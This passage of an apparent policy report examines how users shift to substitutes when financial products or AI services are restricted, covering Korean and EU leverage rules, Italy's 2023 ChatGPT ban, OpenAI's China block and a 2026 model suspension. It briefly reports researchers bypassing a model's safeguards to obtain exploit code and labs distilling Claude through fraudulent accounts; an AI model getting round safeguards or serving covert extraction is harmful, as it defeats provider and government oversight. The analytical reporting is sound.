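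This kind of displacement does not necessarily move investors to a less safe provider. US-listed funds trade on exchanges supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a buyer cannot lose more than the purchase price. The provider may protect an investor as well as a Korean one would. The product can still be riskier, since a fund that triples daily movements loses money faster in a falling market than one that doubles them. An offshore crypto exchange that offers leverage of 100:1 may be both a less safe provider and a source of riskier products. A single harm ratio for Korean "foreign trading" would therefore be misleading, and an estimate has to separate the US funds from the crypto exchanges.

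### Extending a rule to the substitutes

Regulators can respond to displacement by applying the same rule to the product or provider that people move to. South Korea did this for foreign leveraged funds. Since December 2025, first-time buyers of these funds have had to take a short online course, as buyers of Korean leveraged funds already had to. In January 2026 the government announced that it would extend the minimum deposit of 10 million won for domestic leveraged funds to foreign ones. At the same time, it planned to allow Korean funds that double the movement of a single share, a product that investors had been buying abroad.

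Korea can apply these rules without any power over the American funds, because most Koreans buy them through a Korean broker, which the government regulates. It has no such intermediary to regulate when someone sends cryptocurrency to a foreign exchange and trades there.

The EU solved part of the same problem within its internal market. Many CFD brokers are based in Cyprus, and a client in a strict country might have escaped the rules by choosing a broker from a lenient one. The Cypriot regulator therefore requires its brokers to follow the measures of the country where the client lives, as ESMA's overview of national rules shows, so a German client of a Cypriot broker gets the German limits.

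Product definitions leave other gaps. When Britain made its CFD rules permanent in 2019, it included options whose value moves one-to-one with the underlying price. Otherwise a broker could have sold nearly the same bet under another name. By early 2020, no EU regulator had used its product intervention powers on anything other than CFDs and binary options, although ESMA was watching the trade in turbo certificates. The powers did not cover fund managers, so a manager might still sell a fund directly to the public after investment firms could no longer sell it.

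Australia is now revising its definition too. In October 2026 ASIC proposed to extend its order to 2037 and to include CFDs settled in digital assets such as cryptocurrency. Hobart reports that Alan Kirkland, an ASIC commissioner, said some products carry the same risks as CFDs but may fall outside the order because of how they are settled. The draft would also bar brokers from reducing the required deposit when a client holds opposite positions, removing any doubt that such "margin discounts" are banned.

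ASIC is also asking whether retail clients should still have access to CFDs on options when losses can exceed the premium, the price of the option. In 2023–24, 85% of retail clients who traded CFDs on options lost money on them, compared with 68% of retail CFD investors overall (ASIC). A wider definition can stop licensed brokers from selling a close copy of a restricted product, but clients can still open accounts with offshore brokers. ASIC has not published an estimate of how many Australians have done so.

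## AI services cut off by country: Italy in 2023 and China since 2024

Traders who disliked a leverage cap could choose among many foreign brokers. Italians who lost access to ChatGPT in spring 2023 had far less choice, because the chatbot was only four months old and its main rivals had not yet launched in the European Union. When OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, cut off programmers in China in July 2024, several domestic companies were already competing for their business. Users may get round a short block when they have no good substitute, but change provider when a block lasts and domestic suppliers are competing for them. There is some direct evidence of circumvention in Italy, but much less evidence that OpenAI's block made Chinese developers switch.

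### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of users in Italy, as Liguori and Foco explain in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (2023). The authority saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the model. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT on the evening of 31 March, the day the order was announced, according to casilli.fr's *ChatGPT banned over data privacy* (2023). OpenAI blocked users by location, so Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a VPN.

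On 12 April, Garante privacy published its conditions for lifting the order (*ChatGPT*, 2023). By the end of the month, OpenAI had to explain to users how it handled their data, let people object to their data being used for training, and ask users to declare their age. It also had to plan an age-verification system. ChatGPT returned on 28 April after OpenAI said it had met the conditions (Fortune, 2023).

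The formula for the change in harm omits this result because it covers only what happens to blocked use. The Garante used the block to change the service itself. If the new notices and rights made ChatGPT safer, they helped everyone who came back, including people who had got round the block.

### Programmers' output during the ban

Most of the evidence on how Italians responded comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. GitHub records the time of every public change, so researchers can compare programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere day by day, but it does not record whether they used AI.

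*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. The paper's preferred measure was the release, a finished version of a program that other people can download. Among users whose profile named a company or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the other countries in the first two working days of the ban, about half the usual 2.4%. The difference was no longer significant over the next three working days.

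Releases are rare, so the estimated fall of half among the roughly 960 Italian users who named an organisation amounts to about 23 fewer occasions on which a programmer published a release. The 95% interval for the fall is about 9% to 91%. The same users' total activity did not change significantly, and users who named no organisation showed no effect on any measure.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which added Spain to the comparison and used broader measures of output. They found no significant change in overall output, so the fall in releases is a poor guide to how much work the ban disrupted. Experienced users closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other open tasks), though the evidence for this was weak. Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, became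 slightly more productive, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they could not easily recognise, but allow that it may simply have distracted them.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Code*. They followed users for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks it lasted and four weeks afterwards.

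| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | about 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Part of the ban covered | first four working days | all four weeks |
| Output of all users | no significant change | −6.4% |
| Output of less experienced users | about +8% | −15.2% |

Part of the gap may come from how the studies measured output and defined beginners. The 8% figure refers to the chance that a user produced anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each user produced in a week. Their "novices" are also the newest quarter of accounts, rather than the newest half. Their longer study period doesn't explain the gap, because they found the largest overall fall in the first week, the week that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. Even the direction of the ban's effect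 on beginners is therefore uncertain.

### Signs of circumvention

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that people were trying to get round the block. They used a synthetic control method, which estimates from other EU countries' data what the Italian figures would have been without the ban. On 3 April, the first working day after the ban, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points above this estimate on Google's index of search interest, and they averaged 21 points above it over the week. The index compares each day with the country's own peak, so these points are not percentages of all Italian searches.

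The excess faded over the next three days. People who had installed a VPN no longer needed to look for one, but others may have given up, and search data don't show how many people were in each group.

The second indicator was use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location by passing traffic through several volunteers' computers. The number of Italians using ordinary Tor connections hardly changed. The number connecting through bridges, which are entry points that Tor does not list publicly, was about 9% higher over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that users chose bridges because they would be harder for ChatGPT to detect. That is doubtful, since a bridge hides the use of Tor from the user's own network, not from the website they visit. A bridge would make more sense for someone whose employer blocks Tor.

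If many programmers kept using ChatGPT, the studies of output understate the effect of losing it. For example, if a third of ChatGPT's users on GitHub bypassed the block and worked as before, a measured fall of 6.4% would mean that output would have fallen by 9.6% if nobody could bypass it. Bonabi and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with an additional test of only the first week of the ban, when they thought few people would have adopted a VPN. Output fell by 8.7% in that test, which they consider close to their main result.

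However, judging by search data, the rush for VPNs began on the first working day, so some people were probably already getting around the block in the first week. The later weeks are also hard to interpret. Output was down 7.9% in the first week, 2.9% in the second, 0.7% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth. It could have recovered in the second and third weeks because people found a way back to ChatGPT or got used to working without it, but neither explains the drop in the fourth. That drop may have had little to do with AI, since a public holiday fell on the Tuesday of that week, which gave Italians a reason to take the Monday off too.

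### No record of switching

None of these studies shows whether anyone moved to another AI provider, and the researchers disagree about which providers were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude, the chatbot of the US company Anthropic, and Google's Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues say that Italians had no other general-purpose chatbot to turn to, because Bard reached the EU only in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. Those dates support Bonabi and colleagues on official access to Bard and Claude, but Bonabi and colleagues overlook Microsoft's Bing. An Associated Press report in TribLive noted on the day of the announcement that the order was unlikely to affect Bing, which used the same OpenAI technology under licence.

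Programmers also had GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code. To test whether they switched to it from ChatGPT, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it did not fully support. If people had switched, the ban should have reduced output less in the supported languages. Output fell by 5.2% in the supported languages and by 8.5% in the others. Bonabi and colleagues treat these results as similar and conclude that few people switched. However, the smaller fall in the supported languages is consistent with switching, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out either a good deal of switching or none.

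Investors seem to have expected that firms could not easily replace ChatGPT. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that Italian companies highly exposed to the technology lost about 9% of their market value during the ban, relative to less exposed companies. That is a large loss for a four-week interruption, so investors may have feared longer or wider restrictions. Share prices don't show what employees did during the ban.

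The displacement share for Italy is therefore unknown, and so is the share of use that continued through VPNs. OpenAI could estimate VPN use by counting the accounts that were opened in Italy and logged in from other countries in April 2023, but it does not appear to have published this count. Many people may have waited for access to return, particularly after 12 April, when the Garante announced the conditions for lifting the order.

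### OpenAI's block on China

ChatGPT has been unavailable in China since its launch in November 2022, according to Caixin Global's *OpenAI enforces harsher API restrictions on unsupported countries* (2024). In February 2023, Chinese regulators told technology companies including Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT to the public, according to Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*. Developers still used OpenAI's API to build Chinese apps on its models. Requests from Chinese addresses often got through without a VPN, although the connection sometimes failed.

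In late June 2024, OpenAI told developers by email that it would block API traffic from countries it did not support. The block began on 9 July. It applied to China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and other places, and probably had the largest effect in China, where start-ups were selling products that depended on OpenAI's models.

Developers told Lu that the block was nothing new, because many of them already used a VPN or an intermediary that passed on their requests. Only those who connected directly from a Chinese address had to change anything on 9 July. Circumvention was therefore already common in China before the block, whereas most Italians had to learn it in a few days.

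Chinese companies could also keep using OpenAI's models lawfully through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. On 25 June, the day many Chinese developers heard of the block, Microsoft published a guide to moving from OpenAI to Azure. A company that followed the guide changed provider, so its use counts as displacement. But the harm ratio was probably close to 1, because the model was the same.

### Offers to OpenAI's former customers

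Nearly ten Chinese developers quickly offered discounted migration services, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap*. The main offers of free tokens, as reported in Daily Mirror's *Chinese developers scramble as OpenAI blocks access in China* and TechNode's *Chinese AI firms try to win over OpenAI users with special offers* (2024), were:

| Company | Free tokens |
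|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | 150 million |
| Tencent Cloud | 100 million, for new users until the end of July |
| Baidu | 50 million, plus an amount equal to the customer's use of OpenAI |
| Alibaba Cloud | 22 million |

These offers reduced an obstacle to switching. A developer who changes models has to rewrite prompts and test the product again, and Lu names this work as the main reason developers had not switched before. Gambling operators also attract new players with bonuses, but the Chinese companies were targeting one competitor's customers when those customers had to make a decision.

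A supplier's offer doesn't show how many customers it gained. Lu had heard little from customers by the time of writing, and found developers on social media unconvinced that domestic models could immediately replace OpenAI's. Zhipu said its GLM-4 model reached 90% of GPT-4's capability. A Chinese technology outlet estimated that domestic models could replace OpenAI's in 80% of common uses, but didn't make clear how it reached the figure. Lu considers developers' earlier behaviour more informative: they had paid for VPNs and intermediaries and put up with unreliable connections to use OpenAI's models, so they must have thought them considerably better than the domestic ones.

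Market shares before and after the block would be better evidence. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much Chinese developers used its API before July 2024, so outsiders can't tell how much use it blocked. Lu draws a parallel with Baidu's gains when Google withdrew from China in 2010. Baidu's share of the search market rose from less than 60% in early 2009 to over 70% in mid-2010, but some of that gain may have come before Google left. A search engine is also easier to replace than a model built into a company's software.

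### Chinese-owned companies and fraudulent accounts

A block by location does not affect a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country. In September 2025 Anthropic closed this gap in its own rules with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), which excludes any organisation more than 50% owned by companies from an unsupported region, such as China, wherever it operates. According to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), the change could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. This figure is one of the few indications of how much use a national restriction on AI might block, although it is a forecast and not a measured loss.

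US companies have since published figures on one kind of circumvention, which involves distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 such accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

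Later reports cover more companies. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six firms of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The same month Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude. It attributed one campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of another outlet's report. That is more than nine times the total for all three companies in February. Anthropic may have become better at detecting distillation, so the increase does not show that distillation grew ninefold.

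The counts are a minimum for this kind of circumvention because they exclude undetected accounts. They provide almost no information about ordinary Chinese users, who might use Claude through a reseller to write code or translate a letter. The regional restrictions also did not cause all of this activity. Anthropic says the campaigns broke its terms of service as well, so the laboratories might have had to hide what they were doing even if Claude had been on sale in China.

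Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for strict export controls, so it benefits when the public takes distillation seriously. It can count suspicious accounts from its own records, but outsiders can't easily check which laboratory was behind them.

Distillation also allows users who circumvent a block to improve the services that others switch to, which has no parallel in gambling. A laboratory that distils Claude can pass on some of Claude's abilities to every customer of its own model. Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai), which all offered to take over OpenAI's customers in 2024, are among the six firms that the US agencies accused. If the accusations are right, a small number of covert users made it easier for everyone else in China to do without American models.

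### Would Chinese developers have switched anyway?

By 2026, Chinese developers had capable domestic models, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sold to them. The blocks did not necessarily cause Chinese models to replace American ones, because Chinese models were already improving quickly before July 2024. TechNode counted more than a hundred of them in the month before the block. Alibaba had launched its first in April 2023, and by late June 2024 its Qwen2 led a widely used ranking of open-weight models. Alibaba also charged much less for Qwen-plus than OpenAI did for GPT-4, according to Daily Sabah's *Chinese AI firms court OpenAI users as it plans API restrictions*.

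Price alone can make people switch. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the four most-used models on OpenRouter in June 2026 all came from Chinese companies, and that Chinese models were popular in many developing countries. Many of those users could have chosen an American model. Some developers in China would presumably have chosen Chinese models even without a block.

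Counting every developer who switched to a domestic model overstates the block's effect if some would have switched anyway. Suppose 100 Chinese developers used OpenAI's API in June 2024, and 70 of them use domestic models two years later. The displacement share looks like 70%. But if 50 of them would have switched anyway to save money, the block affected only the other 50. Of those, 20 moved because of the block, so the displacement share is 40%. No one has estimated the real numbers. Public code on GitHub often shows which company's API a program calls, so researchers could compare Chinese projects with projects in countries that kept their access, before and after July 2024.

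Chinese models may have grown regardless of the block and still have depended on American models. The US agencies describe distillation as the core of the accused companies' development strategy. If that is right, domestic models would have been weaker, and switching to them less attractive, had American companies been able to keep the laboratories out. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures do not measure how much distillation contributed to China's AI sector. Government pressure to become self-sufficient in technology, which grew after the United States restricted chip exports in 2022, would have favoured domestic models in any case.

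China's block lasted longer than Italy's and its users had better substitutes, so comparing the two cases can't show which difference mattered more. Users in China also kept getting around the block even as others switched to domestic models, and the same person can do both. A developer can use a domestic model for routine work and still pay an intermediary for Claude when a task is difficult.

Whether switching to a substitute defeats a block depends on the block's purpose. The Garante wanted to protect Italians' personal data, so the relevant test of a substitute was how it handled that data. Anthropic says it wants to keep its technology from serving Chinese military and intelligence agencies. By that standard, a developer who moves to a weaker Chinese model does less harm than one who keeps using Claude, so the harm ratio is below 1. But the move also gives a Chinese competitor revenue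 and experience, which may help it catch up. DeepSeek estimated in 2026 that it was three to six months behind the best models, so a Chinese developer may lose little capability by switching.

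## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model, stopped working without warning on the evening of 12 June 2026, whereas developers in China had two weeks to prepare for OpenAI's block in July 2024. Fable 5 stopped working for everyone worldwide, so nobody could get around the block. Users could switch to one of Anthropic's weaker models, change provider, or do without.

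That should make displacement easier to measure than in Italy or China. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and four days after it was withdrawn, a cheap Chinese model, GLM-5.2, became available on the platform that supplies most of the usage data.

### From launch to return

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

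At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using both models, including some of Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, the strongest being Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), who had a script send Fable 5 a short message about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m. and received an error message that read "Please use Opus 4.8".

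The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do the same.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity.

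As in Italy, the authorities used the interruption to change the service. A new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. At first, subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after 7 July they were to pay for it with credits. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic then extended the included access to 12 July. Users who did not return to Fable 5 in July may have stayed away because they disliked these conditions, not because they had found a better provider.

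### When the fallback is another capable model

The definitions for capability tiers count a user who settles for Opus 4.8 as having stopped using the blocked capability. The basic formula assumes that users who stop cause no harm, but this is wrong here because Opus 4.8 can also help with a cyberattack.

Suppose that everyone who does not change provider falls back on the weaker model, and call its harm per unit f, relative to Fable 5. With no circumvention, the change in harm per unit of blocked use is

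−1 + (1 − d)·f + d·r.

If r is greater than 1, harm then falls only if d is below (1 − f)/(r − f). If the other provider is twice as harmful as Fable 5 (r = 2) and Opus 4.8 is half as harmful (f = 0.5), the break-even value of d is a third, compared with a half under the simple rule.

Anthropic's tests imply that f is about 1 for the technique in the Amazon report. The break-even share is then zero, so the suspension would have increased this kind of harm if anyone moved to a less safe provider. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The company also says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model, so f is probably well below 1 for the most dangerous uses of the underlying model.

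### Token counts from OpenRouter

OpenRouter passes requests to many companies' models and counts only the requests it handles, so its figures leave out people who use Claude in Anthropic's apps or buy access from Anthropic or a cloud provider such as Amazon. OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing a name in their code, so they probably switch providers more readily than most users.

*Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post about the suspension, gives daily counts of prompt tokens (the text that users send to a model) for 446 models on OpenRouter. The shares below come from the post, and the volumes are calculated from its weekly totals and daily figures.

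| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All companies, trillion tokens | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |
| Anthropic's share | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Anthropic, trillion tokens | 4.6 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| GLM's share, as published | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| GLM, all versions, trillion tokens | 0.4 | 0.4 | about 2.5 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI, trillion tokens | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
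| Google, trillion tokens | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek, trillion tokens | 6.9 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 7.1 |

Anthropic's traffic was 23% higher in the last full week of the suspension than in the week before Fable 5's launch, but its share fell because total traffic on the platform grew by a third. Compared with the launch week, Anthropic's traffic fell by about 5%. The post instead concludes that Anthropic's share shrank mainly because GLM, the model family of the Chinese company Z.ai, took it.

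Between the first week and the last, Anthropic's share fell by 1.5 percentage points. Google's fell by 3.2 points and DeepSeek's by 6.8 without any suspension, so a change of 1.5 points over three weeks is not unusual on this platform.

The published shares may also exaggerate Anthropic's loss. In each of the first two weeks, the seven listed companies other than Z.ai add up to almost exactly 100%, leaving nothing for smaller companies or for GLM-5.1, the older model that already handled 63 billion tokens a day (about 1.8% of the total). In the last week, all eight companies add up to only 95%. The early shares seem to be based on a narrower market, which would make them too high. Counting only the seven companies other than Z.ai avoids this problem. Anthropic's share of their total was 19.1% before the launch, 20.7% in the launch week, and 19.2% and 19.9% during the suspension. If GLM's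 growth had come mainly from Anthropic, this share should have fallen, but it ended the month slightly higher than it began.

Token counts can hide a loss of revenue. In April 2026 Anthropic had 12.3% of OpenRouter's tokens but 46.3% of the spending (Codesota, *OpenRouter trends*, 2026). Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.8 (Constellation Research, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). A customer who switched to Opus 4.8 and used the same number of tokens would have paid Anthropic half as much.

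### GLM-5.2's arrival

GLM-5.2 would probably have grown quickly without the suspension. *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* reports that it ranked second only to Opus 4.8 on three benchmarks of long coding tasks. GLM-5.2 cost a tenth as much per token as Fable 5 and about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8. Two popular coding tools, Cline and Kilo Code, supported it on the day of its release, and anyone could download the weights. Chinese companies had also attracted OpenRouter's customers long before then. In the week before Fable 5's launch, four of them (DeepSeek, Tencent, Xiaomi and MiniMax) had two-thirds of the traffic counted in the blog post.

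The daily figures suggest that the new model mattered more than the loss of the old one:

| | GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, billion tokens a day |
|---|---|
| 2–12 June, average | 63 |
| Saturday 13 June | 42 |
| Sunday 14 June | 36 |
| Monday 15 June | 50 |
| Tuesday 16 June (GLM-5.2 announced) | 262 |
| Wednesday 17 June (weights published) | 600 |
| 22–30 June, average | about 330 |

During the first three days without Fable 5, GLM traffic was below its earlier average, even on the Monday. It jumped only when GLM-5.2 appeared, so the suspension alone caused no rush to Z.ai. Displacement is still possible, since developers who ignored the ageing GLM-5.1 might have wanted GLM-5.2 because they had lost Fable 5.

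GLM-5.2 rose quickly and then plateaued, which is also normal for a new model. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used earlier OpenRouter data and found that new models typically gain users fast and level off within weeks, with some attracting new users and others taking use from competitors. Unusually, GLM-5.1 also surged, to 345 billion tokens on 17 June, before collapsing two days later. Some software may have sent requests to GLM-5.1 while GLM-5.2 was overloaded or unavailable, but the public counts can't confirm this.

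Traffic that moved from Anthropic could explain roughly half of GLM's growth at most. GLM's weekly traffic rose by about 1.9 trillion tokens between the launch week and the last week of June, while Anthropic's fell by 0.3 trillion. If every token Anthropic lost went to GLM, that would explain a sixth of the rise. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept its launch-week share of a growing market, its traffic would have been 1.0 trillion tokens higher, enough to explain about half of the rise. The true figure is probably lower, since some of that traffic must have gone to other companies or stopped.

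None of this gives a displacement share, because the blog post doesn't report Fable 5's total traffic before the suspension and so doesn't show how much use was blocked.

OpenAI may have gained more from the suspension than the blog post suggests. Its traffic was flat until mid-June and then rose by about 0.6 trillion tokens a week, nearly twice what Anthropic lost. A student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), gives a reason to expect this. Lisk estimated how use on OpenRouter responded to prices between August 2025 and February 2026. When one product's price rose, demand for another product of the same type (proprietary or open) responded about 15 times as strongly as demand for one of the other type (95% interval 10 to 49). If a model's disappearance works like a very large price rise, Fable 5's users would mostly have gone to other proprietary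 models. However, Google's traffic fell slightly, and Lisk's data predate both Fable 5 and GLM-5.2.

The US government also limited access to one of the substitutes by asking OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI released it more widely in July. If GPT-5.6 had been widely available in June, more of Fable 5's users might have moved to OpenAI.

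### A comparison that would isolate the effect

OpenRouter could separate the effect of the suspension from the effect of GLM-5.2's arrival with its own account records. It could match accounts that used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June with accounts of similar size that used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Both groups could start using GLM-5.2 on the same day and at the same price, but only the first group lost a model it had been using. If the first group sent 10% of its tokens to GLM-5.2 in late June and the second sent 6%, the suspension would account for about four of the first group's 10 percentage points.

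People who try a new model within three days may also be quick to try the next one, whatever happens to the first. OpenRouter could test for this by comparing how quickly each group adopted earlier models. To calculate the displacement share, it would divide the total extra tokens the first group sent to all other companies by the Fable 5 use that group lost.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison. The closest study is Hua (2026), *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, which examined whether a model with better benchmark scores helps people finish more work. Hua followed 297 developers on GitHub who had used Fable 5 during its first three days. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can add a line to a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) that names the model used.

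In the three launch days, 82.3% of these developers' Claude-labelled pull requests named Fable 5. During the suspension, 0.9% named Fable 5 and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. Most of the Claude use visible in Hua's data therefore stayed with Anthropic.

That doesn't mean three-quarters of the developers stayed, because anyone who switched to GLM or an OpenAI model would leave no Claude label and drop out of the calculation. Across all of the group's pull requests, the share with a Claude label fell from 16.5% in the launch days to 6.7% during the suspension, the same share as before Fable 5 came out. People had probably just used Claude, or labelled their work, more often than usual while trying the new model, so the fall doesn't show that developers left. The other 93% of pull requests during the suspension could have involved a rival's model or no AI.

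The developers opened about as many pull requests without Fable 5 as with it: an average of 4.8 a day before its release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it returned. Access to Fable 5 raised the chance that a pull request was merged (accepted into the project) within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. This is a weak measure of quality, because in a sample that Hua checked, developers had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves. If developers got as much done with Opus 4.8, they had little reason to learn another company's tools. But the results would look the same if many had moved to an equally good competitor.

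When access came back, only 26.9% of the labelled pull requests named Fable 5. This understates its share, because another 33.7% had a Claude label without a model name, mostly due to one developer's custom label. Excluding all pull requests without a model name, Fable 5's share was about 41%, half of what it had been at launch. Anthropic had also capped subscribers' use of Fable 5 and released a new version of its cheaper Sonnet model on 30 June. Some subscribers would have cut back even without a suspension, since Anthropic had always planned to start charging them extra for Fable 5 on 23 June.

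### Anthropic's own accounts

Anthropic knows which customers used Fable 5, how much each used Opus 4.8 afterwards, and who cancelled. GitHub and OpenRouter lack this data, and Anthropic has not published it. In its prospectus for a stock market listing, Anthropic describes the suspension and warns that similar actions could recur and cause "significant reputational harm". Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) gives no estimate of lost revenue or customers.

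The company's total sales show no sign of a lasting loss. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* put its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) for May at $47 billion, and Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* put the July figure at more than $65 billion. In October, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reported that sales were still growing rapidly in the company's filing. Revenue might have grown faster without the suspension, but any customers who left were too few to stop it growing.

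Three days was also too short for most companies to build much on Fable 5. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that the research firm Forrester judged Anthropic's direct losses would be limited for this reason. Withdrawing a model after a year could displace far more use, because customers would have to replace software that depends on it. But they would be more reluctant to rebuild that software for another company's model if they expected access to return.

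### Stated plans

In the days after the directive, most commentators expected customers to spread their risk. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Gordon that companies and governments would explore models from outside the United States, such as those from Mistral, Cohere and Chinese developers. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research predicted that countries in the Middle East would try to build their own. Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might gradually switch to domestic models, but said there was no real European alternative.

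Sung Kim, head of the South Korean start-up Upstage, said his country should become as self-reliant as it could. Upstage stands to gain from such a policy. South Korea already had a policy of developing AI under national control, often called sovereign AI, and had launched a competition for Korean-language models before the suspension. Japan, which had gained access to an earlier Mythos model through Glasswing, suggested it might turn to OpenAI for cybersecurity. Switching to OpenAI would be displacement, but it would leave Japan dependent on the same government's export rules.

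In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that most countries can't replace American models with their own. The cost of training a leading model rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for such systems. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access, run models on computers they control, and keep open-weight models in reserve.

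A reserve model may handle no traffic until the main one fails. A company could therefore prepare thoroughly for the next suspension without its token counts changing, so those counts are a poor test of whether it carried out its plans.

### What had changed by late 2026

The daily counts in *Quantitative Analysis* end on 30 June, so they don't show whether GLM-5.2 kept its users once Fable 5 was back.

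More companies were evidently using services that let them switch between models, as advisers had urged after the suspension. Revenue at OpenRouter, one such service, grew by an estimated 29% a month in the four months to July 2026, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. But this growth began in about March, three months before the directive, so the suspension did not start it.

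*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that some US firms moved work to Chinese models during 2026 because of lower prices. It also finds that use of both open-weight and closed models grew, and that many customers still pay several times as much for closed models, which suggests that switching is costly. Cost was already pushing companies towards open and Chinese models in June. A UBS note dated 23 June, cited in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), found that 60% of surveyed companies were curbing their AI spending, and described a shift to these models.

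No government or large company appears to have reported how much of its AI use it moved elsewhere because of the suspension. Those that want to rely on Chinese models also face new uncertainty, because Western governments have been debating whether to restrict those models.

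## Refusals and capability tiers

The June 2026 suspension removed everyone's access to an entire model, whereas most AI restrictions withhold only one capability, such as writing code that exploits a security flaw.

The simplest way to restrict access is to have the model refuse a request. Alternatively, a classifier can screen each request and pass the risky ones to a weaker model. The provider can also lift the limits for users who prove who they are and what work they do, or release a new model to a few partners first.

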